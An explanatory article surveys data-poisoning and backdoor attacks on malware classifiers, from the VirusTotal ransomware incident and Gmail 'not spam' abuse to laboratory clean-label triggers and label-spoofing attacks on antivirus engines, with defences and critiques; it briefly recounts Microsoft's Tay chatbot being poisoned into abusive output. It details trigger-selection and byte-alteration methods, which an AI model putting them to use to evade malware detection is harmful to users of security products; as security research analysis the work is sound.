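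In its second statement, on 28 August 2015, Kaspersky suggested that the emails might not be legitimate and accused Reuters of taking them out of context. If genuine, the emails are evidence that the head of the company considered causing false positives and believed it had worked before. But they were written more than three years before the printer incident and do not mention Microsoft's antivirus software. It is still not known who attacked Microsoft.

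Arab News' *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data*, a Reuters analysis from May 2016, states as fact that at least one victim of copying had resorted to sabotage. Reuters had reported this in 2015 only as an accusation, which the company denied. Copying was still resented in 2016. Marx said that some newer security companies secretly relied on older companies' data while advertising themselves as more advanced. SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* blamed VirusTotal's new rule on contributing engines for worsening relations between newer and older companies. Security executives had told Reuters in 2015 that false positives were much less of a problem than before, partly because companies no longer trusted competitors' verdicts so readily.

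### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

In 2020, the security company McAfee reported the incident that comes closest to poisoning a malware classifier. Its researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples of it to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. All the samples contained equivalent text, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they had the same compile time, which records when a program was built.

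McAfee concluded that someone had taken one ransomware program and run it through a publicly available tool that rewrites code. The identical compile times fit this explanation, since a criminal group would normally build successive versions at different times. Some of the rewritten programs no longer ran, but antivirus companies still classified them as the same ransomware.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE, lists the case as "VirusTotal Poisoning". It classes the case as an incident, meaning a real event rather than an exercise by researchers. The entry divides the attack into four steps. In the first three, the attacker obtained the rewriting tool, made the mutants from a ransomware sample, and uploaded them. In the fourth, several vendors began to classify the files as the ransomware family, although most of the files would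 not run, and the mutants "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models used to recognise that family.

There is evidence for only part of that last step. McAfee could see how vendors classified the files, but the entry does not identify a model trained on them or give an error rate from before or after the attack. It also omits the number of mutants and the name of the ransomware family. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown, gives the date only as 2020, and cites no references. The original submission, *VirusTotal Poisoning* by Christiaan Beek of McAfee, has "None" under the heading for sources. Beek listed the final step as poisoning the models themselves, whereas MITRE now refers to the dataset, a weaker claim that still has no published support. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database of AI failures, repeats MITRE's description without adding evidence,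 so it is not independent confirmation.

If a company did train on the mutants, a model that sorts malware into families might have given too much weight to features of the one program from which all the mutants came, or learned to associate broken code with the family. A model that only separates malware from goodware might hardly have changed, because the mutants resembled ransomware and carried a malicious label. The attacker's purpose is also unclear. They may only have been testing whether the rewriting tool could hide ransomware from antivirus engines, which would have been attempted evasion rather than poisoning.

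Nobody has published an observation of the mutated ransomware changing a classifier's behaviour. MITRE's entry on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, does describe such a change. Tay used its conversations with people on Twitter as training data. Users coordinated to feed it abusive language, and it began to produce such language unprompted to people who had taken no part. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Some of Tay's abusive messages came from a "repeat after me" command, which involved no learning, but the unprompted ones showed that its behaviour had changed.

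### Attempts to make harmful material look safe

Gmail's spam filter is the best-documented case of attackers trying to teach a security product that something harmful is harmless. Gmail users can report that a message was wrongly marked as spam, and Google uses these reports when it trains the filter. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammers regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

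Elie Bursztein worked on Google's defences against such abuse, so his account is first-hand. It shows that people do try to poison a commercial classifier so that it lets harmful material through. He did not report whether any of the four attempts succeeded, how many false reports the spammers sent, or whether more spam reached users. He said attackers could use the same approach to make a classifier accept particular malicious programs, but gave no example.

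The spammers could also supply false labels directly, since a report of "not spam" is itself a label and anyone with enough email accounts can submit thousands of them. A malware author who uploads a file to VirusTotal has no direct control over its label.

VirusTotal lets users vote on whether a file is harmless and leave comments, and in 2026 criminals exploited this. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* (2026) describes a campaign that offered fake trading and gambling tools. When a victim copied a cryptocurrency address, the programs replaced it with the attacker's own, so that the victim's payment went to the attacker. Fake accounts praised the tools on several websites. On VirusTotal, accounts voted that samples of the malware were harmless and commented that they were safe. People downloaded the programs just over 5,000 times from the attacker's main accounts on GitHub, a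 site for sharing software.

A shorter Check Point article, *From Stars to Upvotes*, called this the poisoning of reputation systems, which judge a file partly by what others have reported about it. Such a system might be more likely to pass the malware if it counted the votes, but Check Point named no system that had counted them. Few engines detected the samples, but Check Point stated that the favourable votes had not caused this. The attackers planted false information that malware was safe, and it may have deceived people who looked the files up, but there is no evidence that it changed a trained classifier.

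### Why the known cases mostly run in one direction

In the attacks documented to have affected antivirus companies' verdicts, the planted files made harmless programs look malicious or added broken samples to a ransomware family. There is no public case of anyone training an antivirus company's classifier to treat malware as benign.

This is less reassuring than it may seem, because false alarms are much easier to notice than missed detections. Microsoft heard about its mistake within hours, from customers whose printer software had stopped working. If a classifier had learned to pass one criminal group's malware, nobody would complain until a victim discovered the infection. The company would then have to trace that missed detection, one of many, to particular files among the millions in the training set. It would also have little incentive to publish what it found.

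But there is reason to think that getting malware accepted as safe really is harder than causing false alarms. When an engine flags a file on VirusTotal, other companies can copy the warning, and one false detection can grow into 20. An engine that finds nothing gives them much less to act on, so copying doesn't similarly help an attacker who wants malware to pass.

Criminals also have less reason to attempt poisoning while evasion, which is quicker, still works. MITRE lists a 2019 exercise in which researchers at the security company Skylight found that adding a single string of text to a malicious file got it past the antivirus company Cylance's AI detector. In 2021, most of the malware that Kaspersky's own researchers had altered evaded one of the company's machine-learning models, although the researchers had no direct access to the model.

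## Hidden triggers planted in harmless files

Researchers have repeatedly trained malware classifiers in the laboratory to pass malware as harmless. No attacker is publicly known to have done this to an antivirus company. Most of the laboratory work uses clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker plants harmless programs that carry a trigger and, once a company has retrained its classifier on them, puts the same trigger in malware.

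The attacker does not need to control the labels, because the attack relies on the harmless files being correctly labeled as harmless. The attacker controls the content of those files, so the attack's success depends on the choice of trigger.

### Choosing a trigger with SHAP values

A good trigger uses features that strongly affect the classifier's verdict. To find them, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, a method that divides a model's score for one file among the file's features. It borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. For a file with *M* features,

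score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

φ₀ is a baseline, and each other φ is the contribution of one feature. Positive contributions push the verdict towards malware, and negative ones push it towards goodware. Suppose the baseline is 0 and, for the photograph renamer, the obfuscated sections contribute +1.4, the imported functions +0.7 and the version information −1.5, while the contributions of the other features sum to 0. The score is then 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% probability that the file is malicious.

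Adding up the contributions over a whole training set shows roughly which features affect the model's output most, and which of their values count as strong or weak evidence. Severi and colleagues used this information in two ways.

One strategy was to look for sparse regions of the feature space, where few training files lie. The researchers took the most influential features and gave each a value that was very rare or was only weak evidence for either class. Because they chose each value separately, no other file in the training set shared the combination after three or four features, which made the trigger strong but conspicuous.

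The other was to copy a combination of values that occurred together in real goodware. Hundreds or thousands of genuine files shared such a pattern even when it had 32 features, so the trigger was weaker but harder to spot. In one test, a filter that looks for unusual files removed all 6,000 planted files with a sparse trigger but only 204 of the 6,000 with a blended one.

### How well the attack worked

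Severi and colleagues tested these triggers on EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, using the dataset's standard decision-tree model. They took malware that the clean model caught, added the trigger, and measured how much of it the poisoned model still caught. The table gives their averages over five runs for a trigger that uses 8 of the 2,351 features.

| Planted files (share of training set) | Sparse trigger, weak-evidence values | Sparse trigger, rarest values | Blended trigger |
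|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (0.25%) | 30.9% detected | 32.0% | 49.5% |
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 10.1% | 20.6% | 37.3% |
| 6,000 (1%) | 2.8% | 14.9% | 23.7% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 0.04% | 1.9% | 17.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so routine tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Larger triggers worked better. With 16 features, 1,500 planted files were enough to bring detection below 5% for all three kinds of trigger. The clean model in these tests flagged 1.1% of goodware, far more than a commercial product could tolerate. A company would set a higher cut-off, which malware can evade more easily, so the attack might work even better against a commercial product.

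A neural network trained on the same data resisted the attack better. The size of the trigger mattered more than the number of planted files. With 6,000 planted files and a blended trigger, the network caught 11% of triggered malware when the trigger had 16 features, 5% when it had 32 and under 1% when it had 128. Extra planted files sometimes made the attack weaker. With one sparse 16-feature trigger, increasing the planted files from 3,000 to 12,000 raised detection from 21% to 54%.

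Some of the blended trigger's success against neural networks was ordinary evasion rather than poisoning. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, rebuilt the triggers and tried them on a clean neural network, one trained on data nobody had tampered with. It caught only 19% of the malware that carried a 16-feature blended trigger, because the trigger made the malware look so much like goodware. The clean network still caught all the malware that carried the sparse triggers. A low detection rate for a blended trigger is therefore weak evidence that poisoning worked unless it is compared with the clean model's rate.

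### What happens when the attacker is less powerful

In the experiments above, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in real goodware. This is much harder with a real program, because most of EMBER's features come from hash functions, and an attacker cannot easily alter a program to give them chosen values. Severi and colleagues found 35 features that they could edit directly, and 17 that they could edit without disturbing the others. Examples are version numbers and the program's stated build time.

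When the trigger used only those 17 features and planted files made up 1% of the training set, the tree model still caught 56–59% of malware with a sparse trigger and 83% with a blended one. These figures come from the runs that Severi and colleagues used to test defences, and may understate the attack. In a separate test, the attacker could not look inside the model and had to estimate SHAP values by querying it. Detection averaged 45%, and Severi and colleagues described this attacker as slightly weaker than one with full access.

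Other handicaps mattered less on their own. An attacker who could edit every feature but had no access to the tree model computed the trigger on a neural network and still cut detection by about 82 percentage points. An attacker with the right kind of model but only a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it. But the handicaps add up. The attacker in the study closest to a cautious outsider could edit only 17 features and had the wrong model, a fifth of the data and a blended trigger. This attacker reduced detection by only about 11 points at a poisoning rate of 1%, and by about 40 points at 4%.

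Altering a program can also break it. Severi and colleagues tried to add triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs for each of the two models, then ran the altered programs for two minutes in a sandbox, an isolated machine that monitors what a program does. They failed to alter about a quarter to a third of the programs, mostly because a program was already larger than the file size the trigger required. All the altered harmless programs still counted as harmless in the sandbox and with two commercial antivirus engines. Of the altered malware, 61–66% still behaved maliciously. Some of the rest may have been inactive rather than broken, since 7 of the 100 original malware samples also looked harmless in the sandbox. These losses only inconvenience an attacker, who can discard the failures.

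The method also worked on other kinds of file. For PDF documents, Severi and colleagues used a dataset of 10,000 files and a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. When planted files made up 1.5% of the training data and carried a blended trigger of 30 features, the model caught 21% of triggered malware on average, though results varied widely between runs when fewer files were planted. For Android apps, they limited themselves to adding entries to the list of permissions and hardware that each app declares, which does not affect how the app works. Planting files that made up 2% of the Drebin training data reduced detection of triggered malware to 43%.

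### Fewer files, better chosen

Severi and colleagues picked harmless programs at random to carry their trigger. Tian and colleagues argued that most programs picked this way are wasted, because the model can label them correctly without learning the trigger. They therefore planted triggers only in unusual harmless programs, which would be hard for the model to recognise as harmless without the trigger.

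To measure how unusual a harmless file *z* is, they gave every harmless file *j* a score α_j for how little it resembles the rest, and calculated

*p*(*z*) = (number of harmless files with α_j ≥ α_z) / (number of harmless files)

A file with *p* = 0.01 is among the most unusual 1% of goodware, and the researchers used only files with *p* below 0.01. For the trigger, they picked features that have nearly the same value in almost every program and chose values that hardly any program has.

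Thirty such files, 0.01% of the harmless training files and 0.005% of the whole training set, were enough to poison a neural network trained on EMBER. Severi and colleagues used 6,000 in their main experiments. With a trigger of only four features, the network caught 0.2% of triggered malware. In one set of runs with a 16-feature trigger, a single planted file reduced detection to zero. The clean network had caught all the malware with these triggers, so the misses were due to poisoning, not evasion.

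Most of the gain came from the trigger. When Tian and colleagues put their four-feature trigger into 30 files chosen by an older method, detection was still only 0.8%. When they put one of the sparse triggers from Severi and colleagues into 30 unusual files, detection was 60%. Planting many ordinary harmless files weakened the attack, which may be why the extra files made it less effective in the earlier neural-network experiments.

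One file among 600,000 can have such an effect probably because the network works with each feature's distance from its average. If a count is nearly always close to zero, a value in the hundreds becomes an enormous input, and even a small change in the network's weights can then change the classification. A decision tree only tests whether the value is above or below a threshold, so an extreme value has no extra effect. The attack did much worse when Tian and colleagues computed it on a neural network and aimed it at EMBER's standard tree model, even with thousands of planted files. They attributed this to the if-then rules from which trees are built. The 0.01% figure therefore applies to neural networks, not to every malware classifier.

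Thirty planted files still cut the neural network's detection rate to 0.02% when the attacker could use only 16 features that can be changed in real programs and drew the planted files from different data. On Android, each feature is either present or absent, so the attacker could not use extreme values and needed a trigger with more features. With ten planted apps, detection was 53% for a four-feature trigger and under 1% for a 32-feature trigger. The altered programs also kept working more often than those of Severi and colleagues. In a sandbox, 81 of 100 altered malware samples behaved maliciously, compared with 89 before the changes, and all 200 altered Android apps worked.

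### A trigger that protects only its author's malware

A backdoor that lets through any malware with the trigger does more than its author needs. Criminals want to protect their own programs and gain nothing from protecting a competitor's. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, designed a backdoor that works only when the trigger appears together with traits that one author's malware already shares. Let *T*(*x*) again be a file with the trigger added and *C*ₚ the poisoned model's verdict. They wanted:

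- *C*ₚ(*T*(*x*)) = 0, or harmless, for the attacker's own malware
- *C*ₚ(*T*(*x*)) = 1, or malicious, for everyone else's malware
- *C*ₚ(*T*(*x*)) = 0 for goodware

To find such a trigger, the attacker has to test it on a poisoned model, which can't be made without a trigger. Yang and colleagues solved this by training their own model, improving the model and the trigger in turns, and then keeping only the trigger.

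The researchers tested the attack on about 150,000 Android apps, treating each of ten malware families as the work of a different author. The planted apps, all harmless and correctly labelled, made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. With the trigger added, 74% to 98% of the chosen family's malware got past the neural network, and the rate was above 90% for most families. The trigger also let through 9% to 66% of malware from other families. This share was highest when the chosen family closely resembled other malware, because it had few distinctive traits on which to base the trigger.

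The attacker did not need the victim's exact model. In the three malware families that Yang and colleagues tested, triggers made with a much smaller or larger network still got 90–99% of the chosen malware through. When the attacker had access to only 10% of the training data, the success rate for one of the families fell from 95% to 49%, but with 20% it recovered to 91%. At least 88% of the triggered malware still got through when the company already had older samples from the same author, correctly labelled as malware, which should have taught the model to recognise the family.

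In real apps, the attacker cannot switch on one feature at a time. Yang and colleagues inserted pieces of working code taken from harmless apps, and each piece brought other features with it. The attack still succeeded 79–93% of the time for the three families. A tool that inspects finished models for backdoors could usually detect the blended attack of Severi and colleagues, but did little better than chance against this narrower backdoor.

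### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have paid more attention to which harmless files carry the trigger. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Benignware Are Alike*, proposed putting the trigger in harmless files that resemble malware. Their reasoning is similar to that of Tian and colleagues.

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested the three kinds of trigger from Severi and colleagues on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, using a tree model, 19 features and a poisoning rate of 1%. Of the triggered malware that a clean model would have caught, only 7–16% got past the poisoned model when the triggers had been planted in randomly chosen goodware, compared with 72–99% when they had been planted in goodware resembling malware. The original attack was therefore much weaker on newer files, but choosing better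 files to poison made it effective again.

They also found that a trigger can sometimes be both effective and hard to detect. One of their methods selects values that are weak evidence for either class but often occur together in real goodware. On EMBER2024, this method and choosing the rarest values each got 99% of triggered malware past the classifier, but an outlier filter found only 10% of the files planted with this method, compared with all of those planted using the rarest values. On the older EMBER data, the method averaged 79%, with large differences between runs. Utomo and colleagues altered only lists of feature values and never built the corresponding programs, so it is not known how many of these files an attacker could produce.

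An attacker may be able to make suitable goodware instead of waiting for it to turn up. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added meaningless bytes to harmless programs until a detector rated them as likely malware, and then added the trigger. This is the reverse of evasion, in which an attacker makes malware look harmless. When the detector's owner trains it further on these files, labelled "harmless", the trigger is the only consistent sign that the label is right.

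Xin and colleagues attacked two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. They planted 320 files in a set of 32,000 used to update the networks. On average, 65–73% of triggered malware got past the first network, compared with 5% when they used the trigger without the extra bytes. Only 14% got past the second network, which is designed for very long files, compared with 10% for the trigger alone. Results differed greatly between runs. Combining the method with a more elaborate trigger from earlier research got over 99% past the second network, but that trigger got 65% past on its own.

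Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of the planted files to VirusTotal to test whether real engines would still label them harmless, adding a comment to each that it was synthetic. The files averaged half a detection each, and 1% reached five detections, the threshold for malware in EMBER2024. The researchers took this as evidence that the files would keep their labels. But EMBER2024 counts a file as goodware only if no engine flags it. With an average of half a detection, up to about half of the files could have at least one, and a company with the same rule would discard them. The attacker would have to upload more files to make up for the loss.

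### What the experiments take for granted

Severi and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Utomo and colleagues all assume that the attacker knows which features the victim's model uses. Severi and colleagues call this assumption a limitation but consider it partly justified, because the structure of a Windows program suggests some obvious features. A company's actual feature list is private, and a trigger made of features not on it is invisible to the model. Tian and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors built on different features, in the hope that one matches. Models that read raw bytes have no feature list to guess, but the attacker in Xin and colleagues' work has to submit files to the victim's detector many times and see its exact score. A VirusTotal report gives only each engine's verdict.

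The experiments also put the planted files straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to upload them and hope the company trains on them. If a company trains on 100 million files, a poisoning rate of 1% means a million planted files, about as many as VirusTotal receives in a day. If the company keeps only one upload in ten, the attacker has to upload ten million. An attacker would therefore struggle to reach rates like those in Severi and colleagues' main experiments at commercial scale without being noticed. The attack by Tian and colleagues would be far more practical if a few dozen files were still enough for a training set of that size, but they tested it on a set of 600,000.

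Another weakness of the best planted files is that a company's current classifier is likely to flag them, because they are goodware that resembles malware, while the engines label them benign. A company that examined such disagreements by hand would look at the planted files first. But it would also have a good reason to keep them, because they look like the classifier's false positives, and companies retrain partly to correct those.

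The researchers count an attack as successful when one model classifies the malware as harmless. Commercial products usually have other layers, including signatures and tools that watch what a program does once it runs. A trigger in the structure of a file does not change that behaviour. Severi and colleagues confirmed that their altered malware still worked by running it in a sandbox, which identified it as malicious. Behavioural detectors may have the same weakness if they also learn from public files, and *Backdooring attack against dynamic malware detectors* (Molteni, 2025) examines clean-label backdoors against them. To evade both kinds of detector, an attacker would have to poison two models that measure different things.

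Even so, getting past the first layer helps an attacker, because the later layers may act only after some damage is done. How long the advantage lasts depends on the trigger. Once analysts catch a few samples with a sparse trigger, they can write a signature for the odd combination of values and block all the malware that carries it. This doesn't work for a blended trigger, because the signature would also flag the many harmless programs that share the pattern.

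## Manipulating the labels that antivirus engines assign

Researchers turned to clean-label attacks because they believed that an attacker could not change the labels. Severi and colleagues wrote that labels from several independent engines "would be impossible for an attacker to control". Many researchers still assume this. Two papers from autumn 2026, one by Xin and colleagues and one by Utomo and colleagues, describe attacks designed for someone with no control over the labels. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) assumes only that the attacker cannot alter labels arbitrarily. Under that assumption, an attacker who cannot choose a label might still influence it by changing the file that the engines scan.

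In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can get antivirus engines to label harmless Android apps as malicious, which they called label spoofing. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor) tried to change the labels of Windows programs, both from harmless to malicious and the reverse.

### Why a small change can flip a label

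Many engines still rely partly on signatures, which may match only a few bytes of a file. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) warned that attackers can exploit carelessly designed signatures. A classifier, by contrast, usually works from measurements of the whole file. Some of EMBER's features, for example, record how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs.

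Suppose the photograph renamer's installer is a million bytes long and someone changes nine of them. At most 18 of the 256 counts change, each by no more than nine, so the installer hardly moves in feature space. But if those nine bytes complete a pattern an engine detects, the engine's label changes from harmless to malicious.

A rival of the renamer's developer could use this to poison a classifier. The rival makes slightly altered copies of the installer that the engines flag, uploads them, and waits for a company to train on them. If the company already has three genuine versions labelled benign and adds 27 altered copies labelled malicious, 90% of the files in that small region of feature space will be labelled malicious, and the classifier may well flag the genuine installer too. This is targeted poisoning, so the attacker needs no trigger.

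A criminal could try the reverse, altering copies of a malicious program until the engines stop flagging them, so that the classifier learns to label the original harmless. Yang and colleagues call this attack "evasion" and the other "defamation", although both are poisoning.

Lan and colleagues believed they were the first to analyse attacks that make engines flag harmless files. The doctored files that misled Microsoft in 2013 exploited the same weakness.

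### Harmless Android apps with malicious labels

Lan and colleagues' AndroVenom attack adds to a harmless app a tiny file that many engines already recognise as malware. The app never runs this file, so it behaves as before. The researchers successfully took apart and rebuilt 20,284 of 20,769 harmless apps from the Google Play Store. They added a malicious file to each, then uploaded a random sample of 160 altered apps to VirusTotal.

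Engines flagged all 160 apps, with an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagging each. (The paper's introduction gives an average of 20, which does not match the experiment.) To check that the rebuilding had not caused the alarms, Lan and colleagues submitted all 20,284 apps rebuilt without the extra file, and no engine flagged any of them. In a separate test, adding 55 bytes to a game raised its detections from 0 to 22. The engines also reported the malware family of the added file, so an attacker could choose which family an app appeared to belong to.

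Thirteen detections are enough to label an app malicious under most of the rules used in research. This is good evidence that one person can make many engines assign a false label at once. To avoid contaminating public data, the researchers then had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack. They trained classifiers on about 33,000 apps, including some harmless ones that they had labeled malicious themselves.

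They first tried to degrade the classifiers in general. With false labels on 1% of the training set, or 328 apps, a neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With false labels on 10%, it fell to 6%. The detection rate of boosted decision trees fell much less, from 85% to 84% and then to 77%.

The targeted attack needed far fewer files. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok as the target and planted slightly different copies of it, all labelled malicious. The table shows how often the classifiers then flagged the genuine app. Each figure comes from ten runs. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan are published methods for turning an Android app into features.

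| Classifier and features | 5 copies, 1% false positives | 5 copies, 0.1% false positives | 100 copies, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Drebin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Five copies, the 0.015% of the training set that Lan and colleagues emphasise, are enough to fool all the classifiers only at a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times what many detection tasks allow. At 0.1%, a file needs a higher score to be flagged, so the attacker has to push TikTok's score further. At that rate, five copies never fooled the boosted trees, the best of the five detectors, and the attacker needed 50 to fool them in half of the runs. Even 1,000 copies never fooled the linear model. The two random forests were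 easy to fool, but they caught only 56% and 65% of malware, so a company would be unlikely to use them.

AndroVenom also depends on the classifier not examining the malicious file. Lan and colleagues put the file in a part of the app that all three feature methods ignore, so the engines scan it, but the altered app looks the same as the original to the classifier. A classifier that also examined that part could distinguish the two, and the false label might then do much less harm to the original. Lan and colleagues suggest adding that part to the features. They found no prominent published method that did so, but commercial feature lists are private. Rebuilding an app also destroys its developer's digital signature, which gives companies another way to distinguish a well-known app from an altered copy.

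The researchers tested a defence called Deep k-NN, which removes training files whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space. It often failed against the TikTok attack because the planted copies were one another's nearest neighbours and all had the same false label. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded 90–100% of the time against every classifier. At a rate of 0.1% and with 100 copies, the defence's stricter setting protected the boosted trees completely but reduced the share of malware they detected from 87% to 69%.

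### Windows programs, in both directions

Yang and colleagues designed their attack, Bi-Iocane, to work even if the classifier has no blind spot. They assume nothing about which features the classifier uses, only that small changes to a file leave most kinds of measurement almost unchanged. They collected 241,070 Windows files, half of them malicious, and installed 13 antivirus engines on their own machines.

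The researchers got a single engine to pass, on average, 91% of the malware it had previously flagged, ranging from 83% for Microsoft Defender to 99% for Vba32. To do this, they changed an average of about nine bytes per million. Making an engine flag harmless programs was less reliable. It worked on 10 of the 13 engines, with an average success rate of 86% on those ten, but only 54% on Kaspersky's. The researchers found nothing that worked on ESET, F-Prot or Avira.

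The altered malware does not have to work, because the attacker only needs a company to train on it. A company that runs a broken copy in a sandbox might see nothing malicious and keep the false "benign" label.

For the poisoning test, Yang and colleagues picked 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. They labelled a file benign only if none of the 13 engines flagged it. For each target, they made altered copies that this rule mislabelled, added between 5 and 100 of them to the training data, and trained eight classifiers on it. The classifiers used different representations of a program, including summary statistics, raw bytes, instruction sequences and images made from the file's bytes. The table gives the average share of unaltered targets that the eight classifiers got wrong.

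| Copies per target | Share of training set, per target | Share of training set, all 60 targets | Malware passed as harmless | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 96.7% | 87.5% |

The two figures in the last row average 92.08%, which Yang and colleagues report as the success rate at 0.06% poison per target. But they poisoned all 60 targets together, so 3.711% of the classifiers' training data was planted. A reader who sees only "0.06%" could underestimate the amount of poisoned data by a factor of about 60.

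The smaller figure does have some support from tests in which the researchers poisoned one target at a time, though these covered only two files, the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 copies, all eight classifiers passed WannaCry and flagged Kaspersky's scanner. With five copies, half passed WannaCry and three quarters flagged the scanner.

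The attack hardly affected the classifiers' accuracy on other files. Their average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number, fell by at most 0.15 points from 97.43%. Unlike Lan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did not report success at a fixed false-positive rate. A company that used a stricter cut-off for calling a file malware would probably be harder to trick into flagging harmless programs, but easier to trick into passing malware.

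The 92.08% figure also covers only the last stage of the attack, because it includes only targets whose labels the researchers had already flipped, and they put the copies into the training set themselves. Real dataset builders would leave out many of the copies. Joyce and colleagues took 45,000 Windows programs a week for EMBER2024, roughly 1% of the number VirusTotal received weekly when researchers counted in 2021. An attacker would need to upload about 10,000 copies to get 100 through a random selection at that rate. The EMBER2024 filter for near-duplicates would probably also remove most of a batch of lightly altered copies.

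### Six defences against Bi-Iocane

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences on classifiers trained with 100 planted copies per target. Five were filters that rank the training files by how suspicious they look. Some look for files unusually far from the rest of their class, and one tracks how the classifier's errors on each file change during training. The researchers removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which would have been more than enough to remove every planted file if the rankings had been right.

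None of the filters came close to stopping the attack. The best one, based on the classifier's errors, reduced the average success rate from 92% to 82%, and the others left it between 83% and 87%. Some classifiers benefited more, with the same filter reducing success against one of the picture-based classifiers from 100% to 55%, but these gains did not extend to the rest. Most of the filters rely on planted files looking odd or sharing a trigger, whereas Bi-Iocane's files look like ordinary programs and have no trigger.

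The sixth defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. An attacker who plants only a few files can corrupt only a few of the models. With 100 copies of each target and only five parts, however, each model would train on about 20 copies, the same share of its data as for a single model trained on everything. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time. Against one of the classifiers that read raw bytes, it succeeded 95% of the time with this defence and 87% without it.

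Yang and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates but did not test this defense. It is the most obvious countermeasure, because their attack relies on many similar copies of one program.

### The test on VirusTotal

Thirteen engines are far fewer than the 70 or so on VirusTotal, so Yang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malicious ones to the real service, along with the originals. The average number of detections changed as follows:

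| Files | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 harmless programs | 0 | 25.90 |
| 30 malicious programs | 52.40 | 29.43 |

The altered harmless programs had more than enough detections to be labeled malicious under most rules. The altered malware lost 23 detections on average but still had more than the harmless programs, so it would keep its malicious label under almost any common rule. Label spoofing therefore worked on the real service for harmless programs but not for malware.

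Both changes involved more engines than the researchers had studied. They had found ways to trigger only ten engines, yet about 26 flagged the harmless programs. This probably happened because some engines share technology or copy one another.

Very high thresholds are an exception. EMBER's builders, who required more than 40 detections for malware, would have discarded both kinds of altered file. A threshold of half the engines, with everything below it labelled benign, would be worse, because the average altered malware would fall below 35 detections out of 70 and enter the training set as benign. But such thresholds are rare. Zhu and colleagues found only four papers that required at least half of the engines to flag a file.

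### Why malware is harder to pass off as harmless

The difference comes from how dataset builders combine the engines' verdicts. Yang and colleagues had more success hiding malware from individual engines than making those engines flag harmless programs. But an attacker who wants a malicious label may need only five or ten engines out of 70 to flag the file, while one who wants a benign label may have to stop every engine that would otherwise flag it.

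A rough calculation shows how much harder this is. Suppose 52 engines flag a malicious program and the attacker has a 0.91 probability of stopping each one from flagging it, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 52 is 0.91⁵², or less than 1%. But the engines are not independent. Zhu and colleagues found, for instance, that GData, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and eScan gave very similar verdicts, so a change that works against one may work against all five. If the 52 engines formed only 20 independent groups, the chance would rise to about 15%. An attacker with many malicious programs could then succeed with some of them.

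Waiting before labelling a file also makes false "benign" labels less likely to last. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) examined files that VirusTotal had scanned more than once between 2012 and 2014. Of these, 29.6% gained at least five detections between their first and last scans, and only 0.25% lost that many. The figures are old and describe ordinary files, not planted ones, but they suggest that engines often detect malware they first missed and seldom withdraw many detections. A harmless program with 26 detections may therefore keep its false label for a long time.

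Yang and colleagues reply that an attacker could target more engines. If getting past one engine requires changing about nine bytes per million, getting past 70 would require changing about 630, or 0.063% of the file. They argue that the file would still look much the same to a classifier after this change. They call this a rough estimate and concede that it does not prove that malware could get past every engine on VirusTotal.

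Learning what each engine reacts to is probably a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the size of the change. It takes many scans, and VirusTotal restricts how many a user can make. Yang and colleagues avoided this limit by running engines on their own machines, but Zhu and colleagues found only 36 companies on VirusTotal that also offered a desktop product. Those products are also an imperfect guide to the VirusTotal engines, because all 36 sometimes gave different verdicts from the same company's engine on VirusTotal. On obfuscated malware, they did so for 25–29% of files on average. The VirusTotal versions generally flagged more files, which makes it easier to get a harmless program labeled malicious there and harder to hide a malicious one.

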